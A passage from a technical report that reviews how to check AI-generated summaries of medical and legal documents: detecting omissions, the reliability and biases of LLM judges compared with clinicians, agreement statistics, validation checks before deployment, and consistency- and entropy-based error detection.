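| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Both methods still missed most of the 293 omissions, the pipeline 221 and the single prompt 185. Of the 151 omissions graded critical, the pipeline missed 91 and the single prompt 62. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45, but a reviewer who receives only a low score has to reread the whole note to find out why.

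The pipeline might have succeeded because it resembles the benchmark, which Fox and colleagues also made by listing facts from transcripts. There is some evidence against this, because a simpler fact-by-fact method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, had a paired discrimination of 0.80 on the same pairs. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician co-wrote the study, and ten notes is a small sample. The pipeline's lead is also smaller against a stronger judge. With the second model family, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions and an ordinary judge caught 16.5%, when each flagged 2.1% of complete notes.

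Neither method's threshold carried over to notes written by commercial AI scribes. The team tried both methods on notes from its census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, and the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. The census applied a strict standard, so some notes in the second group probably do have omissions, and the true false-alarm rates may be lower. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, but these figures are probably optimistic because the team chose the threshold using the same notes. Anyone who adopts either method therefore has to set the threshold using their own documents.

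The pipeline also needs a faithfulness check, because AI output can include an invented examination and still contain every listed fact. The pipeline's paired discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.66.

### Facts that survive somewhere else

In 57 of the 293 omissions, the note had lost its main statement of a fact but still contained a full restatement elsewhere. For example, one note no longer recorded a physical finding under the examination heading but still referred to it in the doctor's assessment. The pipeline caught none of these 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught four.

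In 55 of 61 such cases across the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so whether the note is good enough depends on how people read it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would make these omissions detectable as misplaced statements, but they have not tested this. Section-by-section checking fits a review standard that requires a few facts, such as allergies, to appear in a particular place.

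### Who writes the list

Experts can check a summary for omissions by first choosing the key facts it must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), physicians chose three such facts for the discharge summary of each of 30 hospital patients, such as that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact appeared in a model-written summary. The models' agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for summaries by one system and 0.75 for those by another. For the first system, individual physicians' agreement with their six colleagues averaged 0.67. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.29), but the models were at least about as reliable as a single physician.

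That is good evidence that models can look up a named fact. It doesn't show whether three facts are enough, and Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect omitted facts that the physicians didn't list. Only 5 of the 90 facts were follow-up actions, so a summary could omit most of a patient's follow-up plan and still pass. The physicians also chose the facts from the original discharge summaries, which can contain information missing from earlier notes, so a model could lose marks for omitting information it wasn't given.

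A model can easily write a much longer list, but the extra length causes false alarms. Before Fox and colleagues narrowed the lists to the facts a competent clinician would insist on, their model listed an average of 42.4 required facts per consultation, while human authors listed 24.1. The simpler fact-by-fact method, with about 62 unaudited facts, flagged 98.7% of complete notes when it treated every missing fact as an error. But the model also found 13 facts that the human authors had overlooked, spread across 7 of 30 consultations. These were mostly safety advice and symptoms the patient did not have.

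A different problem is that the model can turn garbled speech in poor recordings into definite facts. This was one reason the lists for 19 of 57 recorded consultations failed an audit with the team's first prompt. After changes to the prompt, the input and the audit rules, 4 failed.

Results are much worse when the model has no source to draw the list from. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges could identify incomplete chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. It measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Judges that first wrote a checklist for each question had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51 on 540 answers annotated by clinicians. Across all methods and both datasets in the study's main comparison, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

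This finding suggests that not every list will help. A consultation transcript limits what belongs on the list, whereas a patient's question leaves the model to decide what good medical advice would include. Clinicians and judges often disagreed about what it should include. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about pre-eclampsia and other complications.

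Adding worked examples to the prompt did not solve the problem. With a three-point scale on the larger dataset, GPT-5 Mini caught 57% of incomplete answers, up from 39% without examples, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. It flagged more answers but got no better at telling which were incomplete. Clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. The three judges tested are well behind the best current models. For the larger dataset, GPT-4.1 had applied the clinicians' criteria, so some of the disagreement may come from its mistakes.

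The third option is to check every summary of a given document type against the same fixed list. A summary of a tribunal decision, for example, might have to name the parties, the issue, the outcome, any sum awarded and the deadline for appeal. But a fixed list will miss details specific to one case, such as a trip to Vermont. It therefore seems best to combine a short fixed list of required facts with a model-written list of details specific to each case, and to have an expert prune the second list on a sample of documents.

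### Highlighting the source instead of flagging the summary

CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues, uses a model to score each sentence of the source for importance and for whether the summary covers it. It then highlights the sentences that seem important and missing. The team used labelled documents to set the thresholds for both scores so that, on average, CARE would miss at most 15% of a document's omissions. The highlights modestly improved clinicians' detection of omissions.

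CARE highlighted 89% to 92% of omissions across five collections of medical documents. It catches more omissions by giving the reviewer more to read, so these figures are not comparable with the 24.6% and 36.9% in the omission benchmark. CARE highlighted 26% of source sentences in radiology reports and 29% in consultations, but 62% to 72% in hospital records and research articles. In the long documents, it still failed to highlight at least one omission 56% to 94% of the time.

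Part of that burden comes from how omissions are defined. In the longest records, the model that supplied the labels marked 61% of sentences as important omissions. A summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly include them all, so defining omissions by a shorter list of facts, chosen for a stated reader, would leave much less to highlight.

Whether CARE meets the 15% target also depends on whose labels define an omission. In a small test on consultations, CARE left 6.7% of omissions unhighlighted by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. The thresholds for importance and coverage also have to be set together. When the team set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, the share of omissions left unhighlighted rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%.

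### A cheap check for large gaps

Some organisations can't send documents to an outside model or afford several calls for each summary. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents EmbedKDECheck, which runs on an ordinary processor. It uses embeddings to place words with similar meanings close together, then estimates how densely the summary's words cluster around each source word. A source word in a sparse region gets a high omission score, and the highest word score becomes the score for the whole summary. If the source contains "hepatectomy" and "no postoperative infection" but the summary contains only "surgery", both "hepatectomy" and "infection" should score high.

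On synthetic French medical reports, EmbedKDECheck had a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.91. GPT-4, prompted to look for omissions, had an F1 of 0.80 because it also flagged many complete summaries. Oukelmoun and colleagues estimate that their method needs 0.11 trillion calculations, compared with about 4,400 trillion for one of the GPT-4 methods.

The test was much easier than finding a single missing fact. To create the defective summaries, the team removed about half the sentences from each report before summarising it, because removing fewer often caused no important omission. The method also doesn't measure importance, so a trivial word that the summary rightly leaves out can produce a high score. It could easily miss the omission of Mrs Hale's allergy, since "doxycycline" in summary C is another antibiotic and may lie close enough to "penicillin" to hide the omission.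 It is better suited to catching summaries that have lost a whole section, for example because a long document was cut off before it reached the model.

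## Using a language model as a judge of quality

A summary can be faithful and complete but still badly organised, too long or of little use to its reader. Checks on single claims and listed facts do not measure these qualities. An LLM judge can rate any quality described in a prompt, often in seconds and for a few cents, so developers use LLM judges to compare models and monitor their output. A hospital or court needs an LLM judge's ratings to lead to the same decisions as an expert's ratings would, and most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medicine.

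### Three formats

Judges usually score each criterion, choose between two outputs, or give a pass or fail. The table shows each format applied to two summaries of Mrs Hale's telephone consultation. Summary B is sound, but summary C reports an examination that never happened and omits her penicillin allergy.

| Format | Example question | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Score per criterion | How accurate is summary C, from 1 to 5? | Tracking quality and finding weak points |
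| Choice between two outputs | Which is more useful to the next clinician, B or C? | Choosing between models or prompts |
| Pass or fail | Does summary C say anything that the record does not support? | Stopping or flagging individual outputs |

When a language model judge chooses between two summaries, its choice shows only which is better. If both omitted a patient's penicillin allergy, the judge could correctly choose the clearer one, and a colleague reading it might still prescribe penicillin. Scoring each summary can show that both are poor, but someone has to decide which scores are too low. A pass-or-fail judgment suits a safety check because it gives a decision directly, but it doesn't show how close the case was.

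### What the prompt must contain

A judge needs everything a human reviewer would get: the source, the output, the review standard, and who will read the output and why. The prompt should define each criterion and each point on the scale, settle common borderline cases, and include a few worked examples. It should also require a quotation to support each judgment and allow a verdict of "either is reasonable" where experts would accept both answers.

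The definition of each criterion needs to cover what the criterion excludes. In a medical AI testing programme run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Philips used a judge to score the "impression" section of radiology reports, which summarises the main findings. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, the judge tended to lower its score for groundedness, which roughly means faithfulness, when the impression left something out. Radiologists counted omissions under completeness instead. Anyone relying on the judge's scores would have looked for invented findings when the problem was missing ones. Two radiologists who could see the judge's scores accepted 78% of its groundedness scores and 65% of its completeness scores.

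*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that breaks the judgement into steps. The judge assessed a Mayo Clinic chatbot's answers to patients' questions about surgery. It received the question, the answer, the procedure and the approved guidance. It first checked whether the question was within the chatbot's remit. If the question was within the remit, the judge checked whether the answer was accurate, complete and safe. Otherwise, it checked whether the chatbot had properly declined to answer. Tie-breaking rules covered difficult subjects such as emergency symptoms and medicines. The judge had to give its reasons, evidence and confidence with each verdict. Two physicians wrote 132 questions to expose ambiguous cases, and the team used these to revise the prompt before freezing it for the main test.

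### Studies in which judges did well

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of patient-record summaries. Clinicians had already rated the summaries on the PDSQI-9, a nine-item scale that covers qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the summaries rather than between raters, and 1 is perfect. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while clinicians took about ten minutes.

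The 0.818 correlation is between the median score of seven clinicians and the median score of seven runs of the judge, on 40 summaries held back for testing. Taking medians reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a single run would probably agree less well with a single clinician. Croxford and colleagues also found that replacing one of the seven clinicians with the judge did not significantly change the panel's reliability, but the other six raters were still clinicians. On a second task, with 31 lists of patients' diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

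Collaco and colleagues tested their judge on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians had classified each exchange separately and then settled their disagreements. The judge chose the same one of four categories 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. In terms of right and wrong answers, it flagged 322 of the 357 that physicians considered wrong, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and passed 878 of the 928 they considered right, a specificity of 94.6%. (The paper attaches these two labels the other way round, because it treats a correct answer as the positive case.)

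That is a strong result on real conversations, and the judge was no more lenient than the physicians. But the task was to check short answers against approved guidance, which is narrower than judging a summary of a long record. The chatbot and the judge ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated multiple exchanges with the same patient as independent.

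### Replacing the clinicians in Essen

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* what would change if a language model judge replaced the experts. The team at University Hospital Essen tested six open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, on German documents that clinicians had already rated.

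| Documents | Format | How the judges did |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scores | All were further from the clinicians' median than the human benchmark |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Scores | Most were close to the human benchmark |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Choice | None matched the human benchmark of 91% accuracy |
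| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Pass or fail | They caught between 13% and 90% of major or critical errors |

Each judge used three prompts: the raters' original criteria, the same criteria with detailed rules, and a version with worked examples. A fourth setup used the majority vote of three models. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, caught 90% of errors in the letters when given the detailed rules, but it also raised many false alarms. MedGemma, a smaller model with additional medical training, caught 13%.

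Pakull and colleagues then replaced the clinicians' verdicts with those of a judge that had agreed well with them in each format. This changed 57.2% of score categories (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%) and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons (26.9% to 58.4%). The judge also missed 10.2% of the serious errors in the letters (5% to 18%). If clinicians read only the sections it flagged, those errors would reach patients.

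Some of the changed scores and winners reflect ordinary disagreement, since a single clinician would also sometimes differ from the panel. The audit does not report how many categories a single clinician would change. For the paired comparisons, the human benchmark of 91% suggests that one clinician would change far fewer winners than the judge did. The team also chose the judge for each format using the same documents, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new ones.

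The changed scores mostly moved in one direction. On the hospital reports, the judge overrated brevity almost every time, by an average of 1.31 points on a five-point scale, and usually overrated accuracy too. It underrated the thoroughness of the nursing summaries by about a point. A hospital that relied on this judge would consider its report summaries more concise and accurate than its clinicians do.

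Pakull and colleagues also conclude that the judges' scores diverged most from the clinicians' when the clinicians were unanimous. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their measure penalises departures from a unanimous rating more heavily than departures from a split one. The average size of the judges' errors fell slightly as the clinicians agreed more.

### How high agreement can hide poor decisions

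When defects are rare, a judge can agree with experts nearly all the time without finding a single defect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are defective and a hospital is considering three judges.

| Judge | Defective summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Agreement with experts | Gwet's AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0 |
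| Flags few | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.0% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Flags many | 18 of 20 | 147 of 980 | 85.1% | 0.82 | 0.16 |

If the hospital wants to catch dangerous summaries and can review 165 flags, it should choose the third judge. Percentage agreement and AC1 rank that judge last, and kappa ranks it below one that misses half the defects. None of these measures accounts for a missed allergy being more harmful than an unnecessary review.

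The same thing happened in Essen, where the median AC1 on the patient letters was high, at about 0.84, even though some judges missed most of the serious errors. The combination of model and prompt that caught the most errors had the lowest AC1, at 0.517. Prevalence also affects how well the Mayo Clinic result would transfer. Physicians there judged 28% of the chatbot's answers wrong, and 87% of the judge's flags were correct. If only 2% of answers were wrong, only about one flag in four would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

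The usual agreement statistic for ordered scales gives partial credit for near misses. In the version used in the Essen audit, a rating that is one point off on a five-point scale gets 1 − (1/4)² = 94% of full credit. A judge that rates almost every report one point too high can therefore show high agreement while putting most reports in the wrong category. Combining criteria into one figure hides more disagreement, because good agreement on readability can offset poor agreement on accuracy.

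### Order, authorship and generous scores

Position bias means that a judge's choice depends on which text comes first. Pakull and colleagues presented every pair of discharge summaries in both orders, and the judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. All the judges were less accurate when the human-written summary came second. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%, but that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by only two percentage points.

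The audit also reports that every judge favoured machine-written text. Its main evidence is that when the swap changed a judge's choice, the new choice was much more often the machine-written summary. However, a judge that favoured whichever text came first would produce the same pattern if the swap put the machine-written summary first, as the accuracy figures suggest it did. The overall shares are better evidence. Clinicians chose the machine-written summary in 7.4% of comparisons and called 8.0% a tie, while gpt-oss-120b chose it in 33.7% and never called a tie. This judge undervalued the human-written text relative to the clinicians, but still preferred it in two thirds of comparisons.

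Other studies point to some preference for machine-written text. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges in healthcare, describes an early GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even when human annotators preferred the human ones. There is less evidence that judges favour their own work. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, GPT-4o often rated its own summaries more harshly than another developer's model did.

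Many judges give high scores too readily. Philips's judge often gave scores of 9 out of 10, and it scored radiology impressions higher when they included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as advice to operate. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open-weight judges on general chatbot answers. On a ten-point scale, two of the larger judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison with a better one. When most outputs get nearly the same high score, a team can't use the scores to choose between models or to find the worst summaries. But Collaco and colleagues' judge was stricter overall than physicians, rejecting 50 answers they had accepted and accepting 35 they had rejected. It rejected half of those 50 as incomplete or not specific enough.

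### Unstable runs and weak criteria

A judge can also score the same answer differently from one run to the next. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score the same answers ten times, with the usual random variation in its output. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Pass-or-fail verdicts in Essen varied less, with average disagreement between runs of 6.5% to 10.3%. Turning off random variation makes scores more repeatable but not more accurate, since a judge can give the same wrong score every time.

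Judges also do better on some criteria than on others. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) checked a panel of judges against a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on 640 answers to questions about eye conditions.

| Criterion | Judges and senior doctor (kappa) | Judges and trainee (kappa) | The two doctors (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
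| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

The judges agreed with each doctor about accuracy more than the doctors agreed with each other, but the reverse was true of completeness. The judges' agreement with the senior doctor about accuracy may be inflated, because they compared answers with a reference he had written. Completeness in this study meant answering every medical question the patient had asked, which is easier to check than whether a summary has left out an important fact from a long record. Lower agreement between the doctors also suggests that the criterion is part of the difficulty, so rewriting its definition might help as much as changing the model.

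### Which remedies help

Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion, with a quotation, makes mistakes easier to find because a reviewer can check whether the quotation supports the verdict. In an example from Croxford and colleagues, a group of judges gave a summary 5 out of 5 for organisation because it was in chronological order. A single judge gave it 3, the same as the clinicians' median, and pointed to an event placed at the wrong time. A reviewer who saw only the two scores could not have told which was right. Collaco and colleagues think that explicit steps and evidence partly explain their good results, but did not test the judge without them.

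More detailed instructions do not reliably improve agreement. In a study by Genovese and colleagues, the average error of a judge scoring medical answers from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.94 with worked examples, and to 0.62 with detailed guidelines. That study had only 94 sets of answers and a single human reviewer. In Essen, the rules used to train the clinicians increased every model's scoring error. On the patient letters, the share of errors caught rose with the same rules by 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points for four models, but fell by 9.8 points for MedGemma. Worked examples improved every model's accuracy in paired comparisons, but they raised one model's error detection by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. A prompt that works well with one model or format therefore needs to be tested again with another.

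When the judge chooses between two outputs, running each comparison in both orders is worthwhile. The team can accept a winner only if the judge chooses the same text both times, and treat the rest as ties or send them to a person. At the reversal rates in Essen, this would leave 17 to 34 of every 100 comparisons undecided. It would not correct a judge that consistently chooses the wrong text.

Like a second human reviewer, a panel of judges helps only if its members miss different errors. If three judges each miss 20% of defective summaries independently, a majority vote misses 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 10.4%. Using models from different developers should make their mistakes less alike, but the evidence on panels is mixed:

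- In one study of general-knowledge answers that Genovese and colleagues describe, a mixed panel reached a kappa of 0.906 with human judgements, compared with 0.841 for GPT-4 alone.
- Grolleau and colleagues also got good results from a ten-model vote, but on the narrow question of whether a named fact appeared in a summary.
- In Essen, a majority vote of models from three developers brought no clear benefit.
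- Croxford and colleagues had judges discuss their scores, and the best group's correlation with clinicians was 0.768, lower than o3-mini's 0.818 alone.

The best group in that last study consisted of copies of o3-mini, which sometimes settled on a high score too quickly. Separate votes from different models seem better than a discussion among copies of one model.

Fine-tuning, or further training on expert ratings, helps weak models most. Croxford and colleagues raised a small Llama model's correlation with clinicians from 0.332 to 0.560, which was still far below o3-mini without fine-tuning. A larger model gained little from more than 24 hours of training. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, models trained by their developers specifically as judges did no better than general-purpose ones. An organisation that has to use a small model on its own computers may benefit from fine-tuning, but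 others should probably try a stronger model first.

Girrbach and colleagues offer a partial remedy for tied and unstable scores. Instead of taking the single score that a judge writes, their method averages the possible scores by the probability the model gives each one:

score = Σ (rating × probability of that rating).

If a model puts a 60% probability on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5, the probability-weighted average is 4.4. Using this average made judges up to five percentage points more accurate at identifying the better of two answers. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it does not correct a judge that puts high probability on the wrong score.

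### What stronger models might change

The Essen audit did not include the strongest commercial models, and all the judges in the studies above are now well behind the best available. The judges' exact error rates should not be applied to a system built on a late-2026 model. The favourable results are also dated, since o3-mini is now an old model.

Evidence on larger commercial models is still mixed. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study in global health, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, among others, to score clinical content on 11 criteria. Collaco and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study and report that the best judge matched human evaluators on only four criteria. Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 test covered the narrower task of checking single claims. The frontier model they tested missed about a fifth of the unsupported claims, although some of the benchmark's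 labels are probably wrong.

Stronger models will probably miss fewer errors and reverse fewer choices when the order of the options changes. But more reasoning does not improve a judge in every way. In Essen, with the detailed rules, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B caught 62% of serious errors while the ordinary version caught 90%, although a larger share of the reasoning version's flags were correct. The arithmetic of rare defects applies to any judge, and a better model cannot settle what a criterion means when experts interpret it differently. Data protection law also limits European hospitals' ability to send patient records to outside companies, so many will need test results for models they can run themselves.

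### Checks before use

A team should decide what results it will accept before it tests a judge. A judge that will screen summaries for errors should pass these checks:

1. **Use the real task.** Test the judge on the organisation's own documents, in the format it will use. Good scores on a five-point scale are not evidence that it can find errors.
2. **Use new cases.** Freeze the model and prompt, then test them on documents that nobody used to develop the prompt.
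3. **Hide the verdicts.** Have at least two experts label the outputs without seeing the judge's answers, and compare the judge's agreement with theirs on the same items.
4. **Count both kinds of mistake.** Report sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, with a separate sensitivity for critical errors, and work out how many flags would be correct at the expected defect rate.
5. **Plant errors and harmless changes.** Philips altered radiology reports by swapping left and right, inserting negations and deleting content, and made other changes that should not have affected the verdict. A useful judge reacts to the first group and ignores the second. Planted omissions are essential, since judges miss so many.
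6. **Repeat the test.** Run a sample of outputs about ten times, and see how often the pass-or-fail verdict changes.
7. **Compare the decisions.** Work out which outputs would have reached their readers under the judge and under the experts, and have someone read every critical error that the judge passed.

If the judge will also choose between models, the team should swap the order of the outputs in each pair and include some human-written texts. The team should test the judge again after any change to its model or prompt. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), NHS England lists replacing the judge's model as a change that needs formal control, and warns that two models with similar scores on general benchmarks may still behave differently on a specific task.

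## Comparing repeated or independent outputs

LLM judges can score the same summary differently between runs, and models that write summaries vary too. Consistency checks use this variation as a warning sign. If a model summarises Mrs Hale's telephone consultation five times, all five summaries will probably mention doxycycline, because the record does. An invented examination may appear in only one or two, because nothing in the record supports it.

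### Sampling one model several times

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to articles that GPT-3 had written from memory, with no source to check them against. *SAC3* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the model first answers with little random variation, then answers the same prompt several more times with more variation. Another program compares the first answer with the others and scores it from 0 (all agree with it) to 1 (none do). *SelfCheckGPT* tried five ways of comparing answers, including shared word sequences, entailment models and prompting a language model. Its good results on GPT-3 are now dated, but later methods keep the same design. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares single facts instead of sentences, and reports that this made detected errors easier to correct.

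Suppose the model that wrote the defective summary C writes five more summaries of the same record.

| Claim in summary C | Other summaries that include it | In the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline for five days | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| No fever | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Examination confirmed the infection | 1 of 5 | No |

Counting how many summaries include each claim separates the invented examination from the prescription, but barely separates it from the absence of fever, which a good summary may leave out. It helps to distinguish claims that other summaries contradict from claims they don't mention. If the other four summaries call the infection possible, they contradict C. None of them says that Mrs Hale had a fever, so any that leave out the absence of fever don't contradict it.

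When a source is available, checking a claim against it is more direct than comparing runs. Consistency across runs is probably most useful as an additional signal for claims that are hard to check, and for extracted fields, where answers are short and easy to compare.

### Semantic entropy

Two runs can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy in bits is

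H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered one multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.92 bits.

This was above the system's threshold of 1.34, so it passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. The small model's word probabilities had not indicated the error, because the model had put almost all the probability on D in its original answer.

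Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because five identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of such unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. It proposes using the raw scores that the model gives each word before converting them into probabilities. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes another successor, CoCoA, which combines the model's confidence in its main answer with how much the other samples differ from that answer. Both methods need internal model data that not every commercial service provides.

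### When several answers are acceptable

Entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, but variation is not always a sign of error. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separated three possible reasons for variation: the model lacks the knowledge, the question has several right answers, or the question is unclear. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They then tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models.

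The main test scored each measure on how well it ranked answers from most to least reliable, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several, and the other 15 measures also did worse when there were several. Semantic entropy rises when a model gives varied answers, even if they are all correct. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and names four suitable ones equally often, the entropy is 2 bits, higher than the 1.92 bits of the confused model above.

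Unclear questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one reading consistently, so the measures showed less uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering, without reasoning models, and warn that results may differ for summarisation. Legitimate variety is likely to be a bigger problem for summaries, which involve many choices about content.

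One way to separate these causes is to vary the reading of the instructions deliberately. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that generates several clarified versions of an unclear input and samples answers to each. The total then divides into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between readings + average uncertainty within a reading.

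For example, teams use different rules to define a trial's primary outcome. If a model gives the same answer on every run under each definition, though its answers differ between definitions, all the uncertainty comes from the choice of definition. A better model would not remove that uncertainty, so the team needs to choose a definition.

People also tend to disagree about the texts on which models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the seven studies where the human coding was more reliable, the models agreed with another human coder on about 89% of the texts that two people had coded alike, but on only 66% of those the two had coded differently. A team can therefore use disagreement between models to find which of its instructions are unclear.

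Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, used disagreement in this way on Slovak court judgments. They extracted details of 200 drink- or drug-driving offences, and revised their instructions after seeing the first annotations and extractions. The share of extracted values that were correct rose from 52% to 70% overall, and from 28% to 66% for the driver's licence status. Part of the difficulty was that judgments often don't mention the licence, so the instructions have to specify whether to treat an unmentioned licence as valid.

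### Consistent and wrong

Even with the revised instructions, consistency between runs was a poor guide to accuracy in the Slovak judgments. Two runs of the same 2026 OpenAI model agreed on licence status with a kappa of 0.90, but the model's agreement with the human reference was only 0.51. For the reason the police had stopped the driver, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. The human annotators also disagreed about that field, such as whether erratic driving counted as suspected intoxication or a traffic violation. The model's interpretations evidently differed from the reference, and a second run mostly reproduced them.

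*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often consistent answers were wrong on difficult four-option science questions. Members of a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In 77% of the question runs with the full GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. It was wrong in 52% of all runs, so high agreement gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly consistent answers to 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those.

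These rates should not be applied to summaries or extractions, because the questions were chosen to be hard and the models had no document to consult. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) provides closer evidence. Seven models extracted calcium-binding measurements from 18 research papers, with five runs of each model on each paper. A model's five runs were all right for 76.4% of fields, all wrong for 4.4%, and mixed for the rest. When all five runs agreed, the value was therefore wrong at most about 5.4% of the time, compared with about 11% for a single run. Agreement probably helps more here because the answer is in the paper, so more of the errors are occasional slips.

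In a second task, the models judged whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria.

| Split among five runs of one model | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

If even one of the five runs gave a different answer, that was a strong sign that the majority answer might be wrong. A 3–2 majority on a yes-or-no question was little better than a coin toss. The table covers only the judgements on which two human reviewers agreed, so it leaves out the 20.9% that were probably hardest.

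Changing the input can expose some errors that rerunning the same input misses. Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 model kept the same majority answer across the different orders for only 35% of questions, and the full model for 56%. Much of their apparent confidence depended on where an option appeared. A team could reorder the exhibits in a court bundle or the papers in a batch, keeping dates attached so that the sequence of events stays clear. This idea is extrapolated from multiple-choice questions and needs testing on documents.

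Another option is to reword the prompt and check whether the answer changes. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) does this by adding phrases that express certainty or doubt, but it used text-davinci-003, a model from 2022. A reworded prompt must keep the same meaning, or a different answer may be correct for the new question.

### Different models often make the same mistake

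Using different models can correct mistakes that one model repeats. In the brain-tissue task, a majority vote over five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, while a vote across five different models matched them 93.3% of the time. The gain would have been larger if the models' errors had been unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

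| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

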